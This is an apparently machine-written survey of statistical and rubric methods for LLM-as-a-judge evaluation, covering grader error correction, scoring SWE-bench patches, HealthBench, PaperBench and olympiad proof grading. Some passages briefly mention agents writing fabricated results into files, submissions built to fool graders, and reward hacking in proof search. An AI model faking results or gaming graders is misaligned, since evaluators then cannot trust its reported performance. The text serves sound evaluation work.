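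The example assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on both models' outputs. Suppose its specificity is actually 0.90 on model B's outputs, perhaps because B's mistakes are easier to detect. B's corrected rate is then (0.50 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.40/0.80, or 50%, and A's lead falls from 14 points to 7. Evaluators comparing models should therefore measure the grader's error rates on each model's outputs separately.

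*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which using the wrong error rates was much more damaging. Two graders marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known correct answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that false gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points.

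The cause is the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate rates removed the false lead, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better.

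Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and the difference in J between models. A large difference rules out correcting the models' scores with shared error rates, which can also mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two models had almost equal true scores and their J values did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, a statistically significant gap. When J is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for an estimator that gives a better result.

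### The width of the confidence interval

Grading more outputs makes the observed rate more precise, but it doesn't improve the estimates of the grader's error rates, which come from the human labels. Lee and colleagues combine both sources of uncertainty. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²,

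where p is the observed rate on n graded outputs, and people have labelled a further m₀ bad outputs and m₁ good ones. The first term is the ordinary sampling error of the observed rate. The other two come from the uncertainty in specificity and sensitivity, and dividing by J² enlarges all three.

For model A, suppose the grader reads 1,000 outputs and people label 100 good and 100 bad ones. The raw score would be 60% plus or minus 3 points. The corrected score is 57% plus or minus 8. Grading a million outputs would only reduce the margin to about 7, because the labels would still limit it. If model B has its own 200 labels and a specificity of 0.90, A's 7-point lead has a margin of about 10 points, so even 400 labels in total don't establish which model is better. (Running both models on the same tasks would narrow this somewhat.)

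In simulations with 1,000 graded outputs and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues found that the usual interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except where the grader's two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected interval, which is wider, contained it about 95% of the time. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' replies, the corrected intervals also contained the true rate as often as intended, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

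The evaluator can narrow the interval by choosing the ratio of bad to good outputs to label. The best ratio is roughly (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)], where p is the share of outputs the grader accepts. For model A, the ratio is 0.94, or almost equal numbers of each. If the grader accepted 80% of the outputs, the ratio would be 0.35, or about 26 bad outputs in every 100 labeled, because the score would then depend mostly on how the grader treats good outputs.

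Sometimes the grader isn't worth using, because human labels alone give a more precise estimate. If people labelled 200 random outputs from model A and the evaluator reported the share they accepted, the margin would be about 7 points, slightly smaller than the 8 points from the corrected grader. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the corrected grader gives the smaller margin. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and the true rate must not be too close to 0 or 100%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met these conditions, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, even GPT-4.1-mini met them.

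### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula uses the labelled outputs only to learn the grader's error rates. But if they are a random sample of the model's outputs, they also contain direct evidence of its score. Prediction-powered inference uses both. It starts from the grader's acceptance rate on many unlabelled outputs and adds the average difference between the human and grader verdicts on the labelled ones:

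estimate = grader's rate on unlabelled outputs + (human rate − grader's rate on labelled outputs).

Suppose the grader accepts 60% of 1,000 unlabelled outputs. On 200 outputs labelled by people, the grader accepts 58% and the people accept 55%. The grader's rate is 3 points too high on the labelled outputs, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 3 = 57%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts the grader's weight by adding only a fraction of the difference between the grader's two rates to the human rate. With a fraction of 0.6, which is about the best value for model A, the estimate is 55 + 0.6 × (60 − 58) = 56.2%. For a worthless grader, the best fraction is zero, so the estimate is just the human rate. With the best fraction, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone.

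For model A, with 1,000 graded outputs and a further 200 labelled ones, the formulas give these margins:

| Method | 95% margin, in points | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader score | ±3 | The grader's errors cancel |
| Correction formula | ±8 | The grader's error rates are the same on labelled and unlabelled outputs |
| Human labels only | ±7 | The labelled outputs are a random sample |
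| PPI++ | ±5 | The labelled outputs are a random sample |

A method's assumptions matter as much as its margins. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula because it still works when the share of good outputs in the labelled set differs from the share in the outputs being scored, as it often does when the labelled set is old or deliberately balanced. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that case. But the formula assumes that the grader's error rates carry over from the labelled set, and that assumption failed badly in Fiedler's biology comparison. PPI++, using labels for each model, at least put Gemma ahead there, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true value. PPI++ is the better default for a new comparison in which a fresh random sample of each model's outputs is labelled. The correction formula suits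 a labelled set that the evaluator can't redraw, provided there is evidence that the grader's error rates carry over.

With very few labels, it may be worth accepting some bias to get a less variable estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the grader's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range computed from the labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. Grouping the outputs by the grader's confidence and estimating separate rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest with the fewest labels.

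### How many labels a grader can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that if a grader's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score, no unbiased method of correcting the score can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit holds however many outputs the grader reads.

The proof depends on the correlation ρ between the grader's verdicts and the true labels. Using the grader is at best equivalent to multiplying the number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), and under the stated condition ρ² can't exceed one half. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader rejects 5 of the 10 wrong answers and 5 of the 90 right ones. The grader agrees with the true labels on 90% of the questions, but half of its rejections are mistakes. Here ρ² is about 0.20, so the grader reduces the number of human labels needed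 by at most about a fifth.

In the experiments, the benefit was usually well below the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, graders that gave yes-or-no verdicts helped less than doubling the number of labels would have, except when the strongest models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Having graders output their confidence as a probability helped a little.

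The theorem assumes unbiased estimates and randomly chosen labels, so it does not rule out the modest gains that Shen and colleagues get by accepting some bias. Dorner and colleagues also suggest choosing which outputs to label by sampling separately from different groups, but in their tests this rarely beat the factor of two for the strongest models.

The most important condition in practice is that the grader is no better at judging answers than the model is at producing them. This often holds when a grader judges a new, stronger model without help. It often fails when checking an answer is easier than producing one, as it was for the small matcher with stored answers in Chandak and colleagues' experiment. A grader like that can save far more than half of the labels.

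## Scoring partly correct work

A pass/fail verdict gives a patch that misses one edge case the same label as a patch that does nothing. On one task in *IDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, three leading models each passed 91.7% of the tests on all five attempts but scored zero. An evaluator can distinguish partly correct patches from useless ones by measuring the share of tests each patch passes or by having a grader mark it against a rubric.

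### The fraction of tests passed

The count should cover only the fail-to-pass tests, which check whether the patch solves the new problem. In an example from *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a patch that passes seven of ten such tests scores 0.70, although the task remains unsolved. Including the pass-to-pass tests would make the score almost meaningless, because an empty patch would pass 98% of the suite in a task with SWE-bench's median numbers, one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

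But if a task has a single fail-to-pass test, the fraction of these tests that a patch passes can only be 0 or 1. On SWE-bench Verified, Gerek and colleagues found that 2,999 of 3,606 failing patches (83%) passed none of their fail-to-pass tests, so most failures would still score 0. Tests can also fail together. In the pylint task that OpenAI criticised, a patch whose helper has a different name from the one the tests expect fails before any test of the diagrams runs, so it scores 0 even if the diagrams are right.

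Another weakness of scoring by the share of tests passed is that every test counts equally. A requirement with 40 tests has 40 times the weight of a requirement with one, whatever their importance. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) avoids this by scoring the share of requirements met rather than tests passed. A program that passes most of its tests may also still need a lot of work. *IDE-Bench* points out that the last few failures often concern formatting, ordering or off-by-one errors, which can take disproportionate effort to fix.

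The fraction of checks passed is more useful when each task has many separate checks. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of research tasks, the stronger agents passed about 65% of the checks on tasks they failed, while weaker agents passed about 52%.

### Rubric scores for 7,291 patches

Gerek and colleagues tested whether a rubric could distinguish between failed patches that tests score the same. They used the patches and published test results of fifteen systems submitted to the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard between June 2024 and December 2025. For each of the 500 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the project as it stood before the fix and wrote one rubric, with a median of ten criteria. GPT-5.4 then graded each patch once, without running it or opening the project, and the score was the weighted share of criteria met. The median cost was 25 cents to write a rubric and half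 a cent to grade a patch, so adding another system to the comparison would cost only a few dollars.

Patches that passed the tests scored 0.836 on average, compared with 0.513 for patches that failed. But about 18% of failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch, and about 8% of passing patches scored no higher than the average failing one.

Some tasks are harder than others, so it is fairer to compare patches for the same task. In 400 tasks, at least one patch passed and at least one failed. The mean AUROC within these tasks was 0.826, so a passing patch outscored a failing one for the same task about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. In 109 of these tasks, every passing patch outscored every failing one, but in 35 the scores were no better than guessing.

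The scores also varied with how a patch had failed:

| Test record of the patch | Mean rubric score |
|---|---|
| Passes every required test | 0.836 |
| Passes some fail-to-pass tests | 0.719 |
| Passes all fail-to-pass tests but breaks something that worked before | 0.684 |
| Passes no fail-to-pass tests | 0.474 |

Gerek and colleagues then ranked the fifteen systems by the mean score of their failing patches alone. The result was nearly the same as the ranking by share of tasks solved. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.968. With fifteen systems, this means that a system's positions in the two rankings typically differ by about one place. The correlation was still 0.914 on the 42 tasks that every system failed, so differences in which tasks the systems failed don't explain the match.

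The obvious explanation is that stronger systems come closer to a solution when they fail. The test records give this some support, since only 3.8% of the weakest system's failing patches passed any fail-to-pass tests, compared with 29.8% of the strongest system's. But stronger systems may also write patches that merely look better to a grader, and more of their "failures" may be correct patches that faulty tests rejected. The study can't separate these explanations, because that would require people who know the projects to rank the failing patches.

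The gap between the average rubric scores of a system's passing and failing patches also shrank, from 0.480 for the weakest system to 0.062 for the strongest, which used Claude Opus 4.5. Current agents are stronger still, so a rubric score will probably not show clearly which of their patches work.

### How much the size of a score means

All of these results concern the order of the scores. Test labels are yes or no, so they can show that a higher score makes a pass more likely, but they can't show that a patch with 0.7 is closer to finished than one with 0.6. Nor did the tuning of the method aim at this. Gerek and colleagues used an automatic search to improve the instructions for writing rubrics, and the search gave full credit whenever a failing patch scored below 1, whether it scored 0.95 or 0.05. (The search used 85 of the 500 tasks. AUROC was higher on the other 415, at 0.838, so tuning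 on test labels did not inflate the overall result.)

A score of 1 is an unrealistic standard for good work. The human reference solutions averaged 0.814, slightly below the average for passing patches, and 47 of the 500 scored under 0.5. A reference solution can lose marks because a criterion is unnecessary, the solution has a real shortcoming or the grader made a mistake. The averages don't show how often each happened.

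Scores depend much more on the rubric than on the grading run. On 100 tasks, Gerek and colleagues graded four patches per task five times with the same rubric, then had Claude write new rubrics and graded the patches again. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.02 between gradings with the same rubric and 0.08 between rubrics. A patch's score differed by 0.11 on average from one rubric to another. All five gradings with the same rubric ranked the four patches in the same order in 63 of the 100 tasks, but two different rubrics gave the same order in only 33 to 37 tasks, depending on the pair.

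Averages over many tasks were steadier, with an AUROC between 0.818 and 0.842 for all three sets of rubrics. An evaluator can therefore trust a comparison of two systems over hundreds of tasks more than a comparison of two patches. To judge individual patches, an evaluator could write three rubrics and average the scores for less than a dollar per task.

Even with a fixed rubric, a single grading occasionally goes badly wrong. One Django task asked for new default permissions for uploaded files. Four systems submitted the same one-line change and nothing else. Three of these patches scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24.

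The model that wrote the rubrics may also have memorized the reference solutions, since all 500 tasks were public before it was trained. To test how much this could matter, Gerek and colleagues measured how closely each passing patch resembled the reference. They replaced variable names, numbers and text strings with placeholders, then counted how many of the reference's three-token sequences also appeared in the patch. In 38% of passing patches, fewer than half of the reference's sequences appeared.

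The AUROC for separating these differently written patches from failures was 0.763, compared with 0.872 for passing patches that resembled the reference. The rubrics therefore did more than detect similarity to the reference solution, but they favoured patches that resembled it. The bias was largest for criteria about which files and functions to change. It could come from memory of the reference solution or from inferring the same fix by reading the same project, and the results don't show which. An unusual but correct solution is therefore likely to get a lower score than it deserves.

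### Three disagreements with the tests

When a score and a test result conflict, either can be wrong. Three of Gerek and colleagues' cases show how.

In django-16667, a form crashed if someone entered an impossibly large year. The form's existing code for invalid dates returned the entered values as text, and thirteen of the fifteen systems extended it to cover large years. The reference solution returns the text "0-0-0" instead, and the tests require exactly that, although the issue never mentions it. All fifteen systems failed the tests. Nine of their patches scored a perfect 1.0 on the rubric, while the reference scored 0.773 because two criteria required the existing behaviour. The rubric was right to accept the nine patches, but it was too strict with the reference, because the issue doesn't rule out "0-0-0".

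The tests were too weak in django-14122. A Django model can have a default sort order, and the issue asked Django to stop adding those sorting fields to the part of a database query that groups the results. One patch left out all sorting fields, including those a developer had explicitly requested. The tests checked only the default order, so the patch passed. The rubric included a criterion for explicit sorting, and the patch scored 0.083.

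However, that very low score was mostly undeserved. The broken sorting accounts for only 3 of the rubric's 24 points. Two criteria, worth 6 points, required the patch to use the reference's own method, and another three, worth 7, described behaviour that the patch arguably got right. With those 13 points restored, the patch would have scored 0.625. An evaluator who read only the total would have correctly judged the patch to be bad, but largely because of points it should not have lost.

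In astropy-8707, the grader missed a fatal error and gave the patch 0.943. The issue asked for two functions in an astronomy library to accept raw bytes as well as text. The patch did this, but it also left a stray fragment of code in another file, so Python could not import the library. The criteria covered the two functions but not whether the edited files were valid Python. The stray line was visible in the patch, and a syntax check would have caught it without a test environment. Anyone who grades code by reading it should run such a check first.

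### HealthBench

Test suites can't grade a reply to someone who describes worrying symptoms, so some medical benchmarks rely on rubrics. OpenAI released one of these, HealthBench, in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, it contains 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria, and 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create it.

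*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes a scoring method in which each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for errors and dangerous advice. A grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total.

Suppose a user describes the signs of a stroke. The rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the symptoms began, 3 for plain language and −6 for recommending aspirin. A reply that tells the user to call an ambulance and uses plain language, but also recommends aspirin, scores (10 + 3 − 6) / 18, or 0.39. A conversation's score can be negative, but the benchmark limits the overall average to between 0 and 1.

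HealthBench includes 29,511 judgments for checking graders, and two to five physicians labelled each judgment. The usual measure is macro F1. F1 combines the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria that it finds, and macro F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met". *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.698 for the open model Gemma-4-31B, compared with 0.672 when each physician is measured against the others. Physicians often disagree about such verdicts. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two physicians independently mark the same replies. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of the verdicts (kappa 0.51).

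A grader can agree with physicians about as well as they agree with each other and still give higher scores than another grader. Gemma-4-31B scored one model 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, did, and 11.6 points higher on HealthBench's hard subset. *MeditronFO* attributes the gap to the criteria written for individual conversations, which Gemma grades more leniently. The physicians' labels cover only a separate group called consensus criteria, so comparing graders with those labels could not reveal the difference. In *MedPsy* (2026), three graders ranked the paper's own models in the same order but gave them different scores. HealthBench scores from different graders are therefore not comparable.

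The criteria can also be wrong for the people an evaluator cares about. Hisada and colleagues compared rubrics they had adapted for Japan with a plain Japanese translation, which kept foreign emergency numbers, drugs and guidelines. The 18 models ranked similarly under both versions, but the verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria they had modified, compared with 7.3% when they only reran the grading.

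Longer replies have more chances to earn points. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length, and on HealthBench it takes off about 3 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, gives both versions. HealthBench Professional is a newer benchmark based on clinicians' uses of AI:

| Model | HealthBench, unadjusted | Mean length in characters | HealthBench, adjusted | HealthBench Professional, adjusted |
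|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 60.5 |

GPT-5.1 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.6 points on HealthBench without the length penalty, but trails by 6.1 points with it. The size of the penalty is a choice, so an evaluator should report the scores with and without it, along with the length of the responses.

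Adjusted HealthBench scores have hardly moved since GPT-5. OpenAI believes the benchmark is approaching a "noise ceiling" for leading models and recommends HealthBench Professional instead, where scores were still rising. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that answers written by doctors, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, so a score in the fifties or sixties doesn't mean that a model does only half the job. An evaluator needs to know what good human work scores before interpreting a model's partial score, as the reference solutions that averaged 0.814 also show.

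### PaperBench

Reproducing a research paper can take an expert several days, and a failed attempt may still contain a lot of working code. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. They spent several weeks per paper writing a grading rubric with one of its authors. The agent doesn't see the rubric.

Each rubric is a tree. The whole paper is at the top, and its main contributions are below it, divided into smaller and smaller requirements. The 8,316 requirements at the ends of the branches are each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes, and the grader marks them pass or fail. Every score higher up is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Suppose a paper has two experiments, with weights 3 and 1. If the agent meets half the weighted requirements of the first and all those of the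 second, its score is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 62.5%.

There are three types of requirement at the ends of the branches: the code looks correct, the code ran, or the results match the paper's. To check the last two, Starace and colleagues run the agent's code on a fresh machine before grading. Running it again also helps distinguish real results from numbers the agent wrote into its files.

Running the code changes scores a lot. OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% on the full benchmark and 43.4% on a cheaper version that grades the code only by reading it. Its scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so grading code by reading it is a poor substitute for grading its results.

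To check the grader, Starace and colleagues marked attempts at five papers by hand and compared the grader's verdict on each requirement with their own. With o3-mini as the grader, F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marking, and grading one attempt cost about $66. The larger o1 reached 0.84 at $830. Human experts needed tens of hours per paper. Starace and colleagues say their grader is less accurate than an expert, and they leave tests on submissions designed to fool it for later work.

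In 2025, the best agent in the main test, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people who had or were pursuing machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 scored 26.6%. By 2026, LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page listed a score of 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. The page doesn't list the grader or the benchmark version, so part of the rise could come from using the cheaper version.

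### Partial credit and finished work

An agent can earn a high partial score on average while finishing very few tasks. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a separate benchmark with 93 reproduction tasks from several scientific fields, reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average partial score of 59.1% but scored above 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 tasks. Someone who wants an agent to finish work unaided needs the number of full reproductions, though the average partial score may matter more to someone who will complete the work themselves.

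Partial credit is most useful for comparing models that rarely finish a task. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 engineering tasks, four models earned full credit on 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. Their partial scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead of the other three.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* adds two kinds of rule to stop a patch from scoring well while missing something essential. If a patch fails a "blocker", its score is capped at a fixed limit, such as 0.60. If it fails a "gate", such as keeping the project's own tests passing and unchanged, it scores zero. With a gate requiring the code to import, the astropy patch would have scored 0 instead of 0.943.

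## Finding right answers that rest on wrong reasoning

A model can reach the right final answer by an argument that doesn't support it. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. The problem is to find every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 assumed g was a straight line, g(x) = ax + b, worked out that only a = 5 and b = 0 fit, and declared g(x) = 5x the unique solution. The answer is correct, but o3 had ruled out only the other straight lines, not the other increasing functions. A benchmark that checks only whether the final answer is 5x would give full marks, while an olympiad examiner would give few or none.

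Checking against a stored answer cannot distinguish o3's attempt from a complete derivation, because both end in the same expression. It also can't detect a lucky guess or a remembered answer. Careful wording makes guessing harder. One problem originally asked whether a positive integer with a certain property exists, so a model could just answer yes. Luong and colleagues changed it to ask for the smallest such integer, which is 3. But rewording does not help with 5x, because the incomplete argument leads to the right answer.

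A reader can check whether each step of the reasoning follows and whether the argument covers every case. In a proof, the argument is the output, so a gap in it is a fault in the output. When the task is to produce a number or a program, the written reasoning is a by-product and may not accurately record how the model reached its result. A flaw in that reasoning shows that the stated justification fails, but the result may still be right.

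### Answers and proofs at olympiad level

Luong and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, built a set of benchmarks called IMO-Bench, after the International Mathematical Olympiad. One part has 400 problems with short answers, which a grader compares with stored ones. In a check of 800 such verdicts, the grader differed from people on only nine. Another part has 60 problems that require a full proof, half of them basic and half advanced. Human experts marked each proof from 0 to 7. The table shows the results for eight of the models, as percentages of the available marks:

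| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 45.8% | 19.5% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

The columns use different problems, so the drop from 60.8% to 3.8% does not mean that DeepSeek R1 had no justification for most of its right answers. Comparing the models is more informative. DeepSeek R1 and o3 almost tie on short answers, but o3 earned more than five times as many marks on the advanced proofs. And o4-mini scored 6.8 points higher than o3 on answers but 17.2 points lower on basic proofs. These 2025 models are far weaker than current ones, but the changes in rank show that an evaluator can't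 infer how well a model argues from how often it is right.

### Why a correlation of 0.93 allows wrong marks

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so Luong and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to build a proof grader. Given the problem, the proof, a reference solution and marking guidelines, it returns one of four marks: 7 (correct), 6 (almost correct), 1 (partial progress) or 0 (incorrect). Its average marks for 14 models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 internal Google systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

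Each of these figures is calculated from one average per model, and random errors in single marks mostly cancel in an average. If a grader's marks are randomly wrong with a standard deviation of 2 points out of 7, the error in its average over 30 proofs has a standard deviation of only 2/√30, or 0.37 points, which is about 5% of the scale. The 14 models' expert scores on the advanced set ranged from 2.9% to 65.7%, so even this poor grader's averages would have a correlation of about 0.95 with them. Without the one model far ahead of the others, the correlation would be about 0.89. A constant bias, such as marking every model 10% too high, would not lower the correlation at all.

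A confusion matrix, which counts how often each pair of expert and grader labels occurs, gives a better view of single proofs. In Luong and colleagues' matrix of 840 proofs, the most common confusion was between "incorrect" and "partial", which are only a point apart. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that the same grader recognised 91.67% of correct olympiad proofs, but marked 98 proofs that experts had rated "almost correct" as correct and another 27 as incorrect. These errors partly cancel in the average, because each of the 98 adds one point to a model's total and each of the 27 removes six, but the 98 are false acceptances for someone who needs to know whether a proof is complete.

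Luong and colleagues describe two serious grading errors, one too generous and one too harsh. In the first, a model's proof inferred that B ≥ C from A ≥ B and A ≥ C, which fails when A = 5, B = 1 and C = 3. The expert gave the proof 0, but the grader repeated the step without objecting to it. In the second, a model solved a geometry problem using an approach that the guidelines didn't cover. Its main lemma was false as written because it left out a condition, but it was easy to repair. The expert gave the proof 6, and the grader gave it 0. Luong and colleagues recommend using the grader to supplement human checking wherever the mark on an individual proof matters.

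They also tested graders on single proofs, using 1,000 proofs with about equal numbers of each of the four labels. The graders had no reference solution or guidelines. o3 was the most accurate, choosing the right label 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Gemini Deep Think had the smallest average error, at 18.4% of the scale, or 1.3 points. Even a perfect grader would have an error of 3.9%, because four labels can't reproduce all eight possible marks.

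Grading needs extra care when a system searches for better proofs. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which describes such a system, warns that the IMO-Bench grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. The paper treats a gap between the grader's marks and the experts' as a possible sign of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task. Its main results therefore include two full runs that people marked.

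### University proofs

Averages look less reassuring on university mathematics. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected 272 problems from ten subjects and had five models write proofs. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1, with two experts per problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements. A proof passes if it scores at least 0.9, which allows for small gaps in the explanation. Seven graders then marked the same proofs using a rubric the experts had refined.

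The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, and the graders passed between 72.2% and 90.2%. The table shows three of the graders (the false rejection rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick follow from the other figures):

| Grader | Proofs passed | Bad proofs accepted | Good proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

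DeepSeek-V3's grading produces the pass rate closest to the experts', partly because its errors cancel out. In 100 proofs, it would wrongly accept about 13 and wrongly reject about 8. The resulting pass rate would be less than 5 percentage points too high, even though about 21 of the verdicts were wrong.

Some of these false acceptances may be small disagreements. A proof that experts scored 0.75 counts as a fail, so a grader that scores it one step higher, at 0.9, has made a false acceptance. Gonzalez and colleagues report many such near misses in mathematical analysis, where proofs often looked sound but contained a subtle fatal gap, such as confusing two kinds of convergence. Evaluators most need a careful grader for proofs like these.

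The direction of the bias depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs about 0.15 too low, apparently because they demanded steps that specialists take for granted. Part of this pattern is expected, because several models wrote poor combinatorics proofs (only 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's passed) and a lenient grader has more room to overrate poor proofs than good ones. Even so, applying one correction to a whole benchmark would be wrong for both subjects.

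Gonzalez and colleagues also tried a stricter rubric that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. They conclude that rubrics have little influence on graders, because GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. This is weak evidence, since the experts had marked only by the original rubric and a grader that followed the stricter one perfectly should have agreed with them less.

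### Errors that a grader names and then forgives

A grader can find the decisive error in an answer and still give it a high mark. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four models to mark 224 exam answers by high-school students, using the reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. One student had to simplify a trigonometric function, find its period, and prove an inequality about it, but replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, so the rest of the answer was about the wrong function.

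Gemini 3 Pro labeled this a "Major Error" but gave credit for the later steps because it judged them valid apart from the initial mistake. It also noted that the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one on the relevant interval. It awarded 11 of 14 points, while the expert awarded 2. In another case, a student tried to prove that a sequence was geometric by checking only three terms, and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini 3 Pro flagged both errors but gave 10 points, while the expert gave 5.

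Mao and colleagues reviewed the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points. In 26 of them, the disagreement was about how severely to penalise an error. In 20, the grader was too lenient about logical gaps, and in 18 the cause was skipped steps or unusual presentation. An evaluator can reduce the most common kind of disagreement by stating in the marking scheme how much credit, if any, a solution can earn after a particular mistake. General advice to verify the work before scoring it did not help Gemini 3 Pro, and the share of its marks that were at least two points off rose from 28.7% to 34.8%.

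The same graders did better on 224 answers that language models had written to the same problems:

| Grader | Students' answers marked wrongly by 2 points or more | Models' answers marked wrongly by 2 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

The last column matters more for evaluating models, but it is still well short of human consistency. When a second person marked 50 of the students' answers, 82% of the marks were identical and none differed by two points or more. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference between the columns to the variety of human mistakes, which are harder for language models to predict. Software had also transcribed the students' answers from handwriting. Mao and colleagues checked the transcriptions and removed bad ones, but some errors may remain.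 The exam had only 14 problems, so the exact rates could differ a lot on another exam.

### Planted errors

When a model writes a flawed proof, the evaluator can't control what is wrong with it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead started with correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They chose a target mark and planted errors that would cost the corresponding points under the marking scheme. Two people independently marked the resulting 48 solutions.

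The two people's marks had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76, a measure that penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70, even with the reference solution, the marking scheme and a majority vote over 16 runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.64, Gemini 3 Pro 0.45 and Kimi K2.5 0.28. On average, Gemini's marks were 1.4 points too high, Kimi's 2.2 too high and DeepSeek's 0.6 too low.

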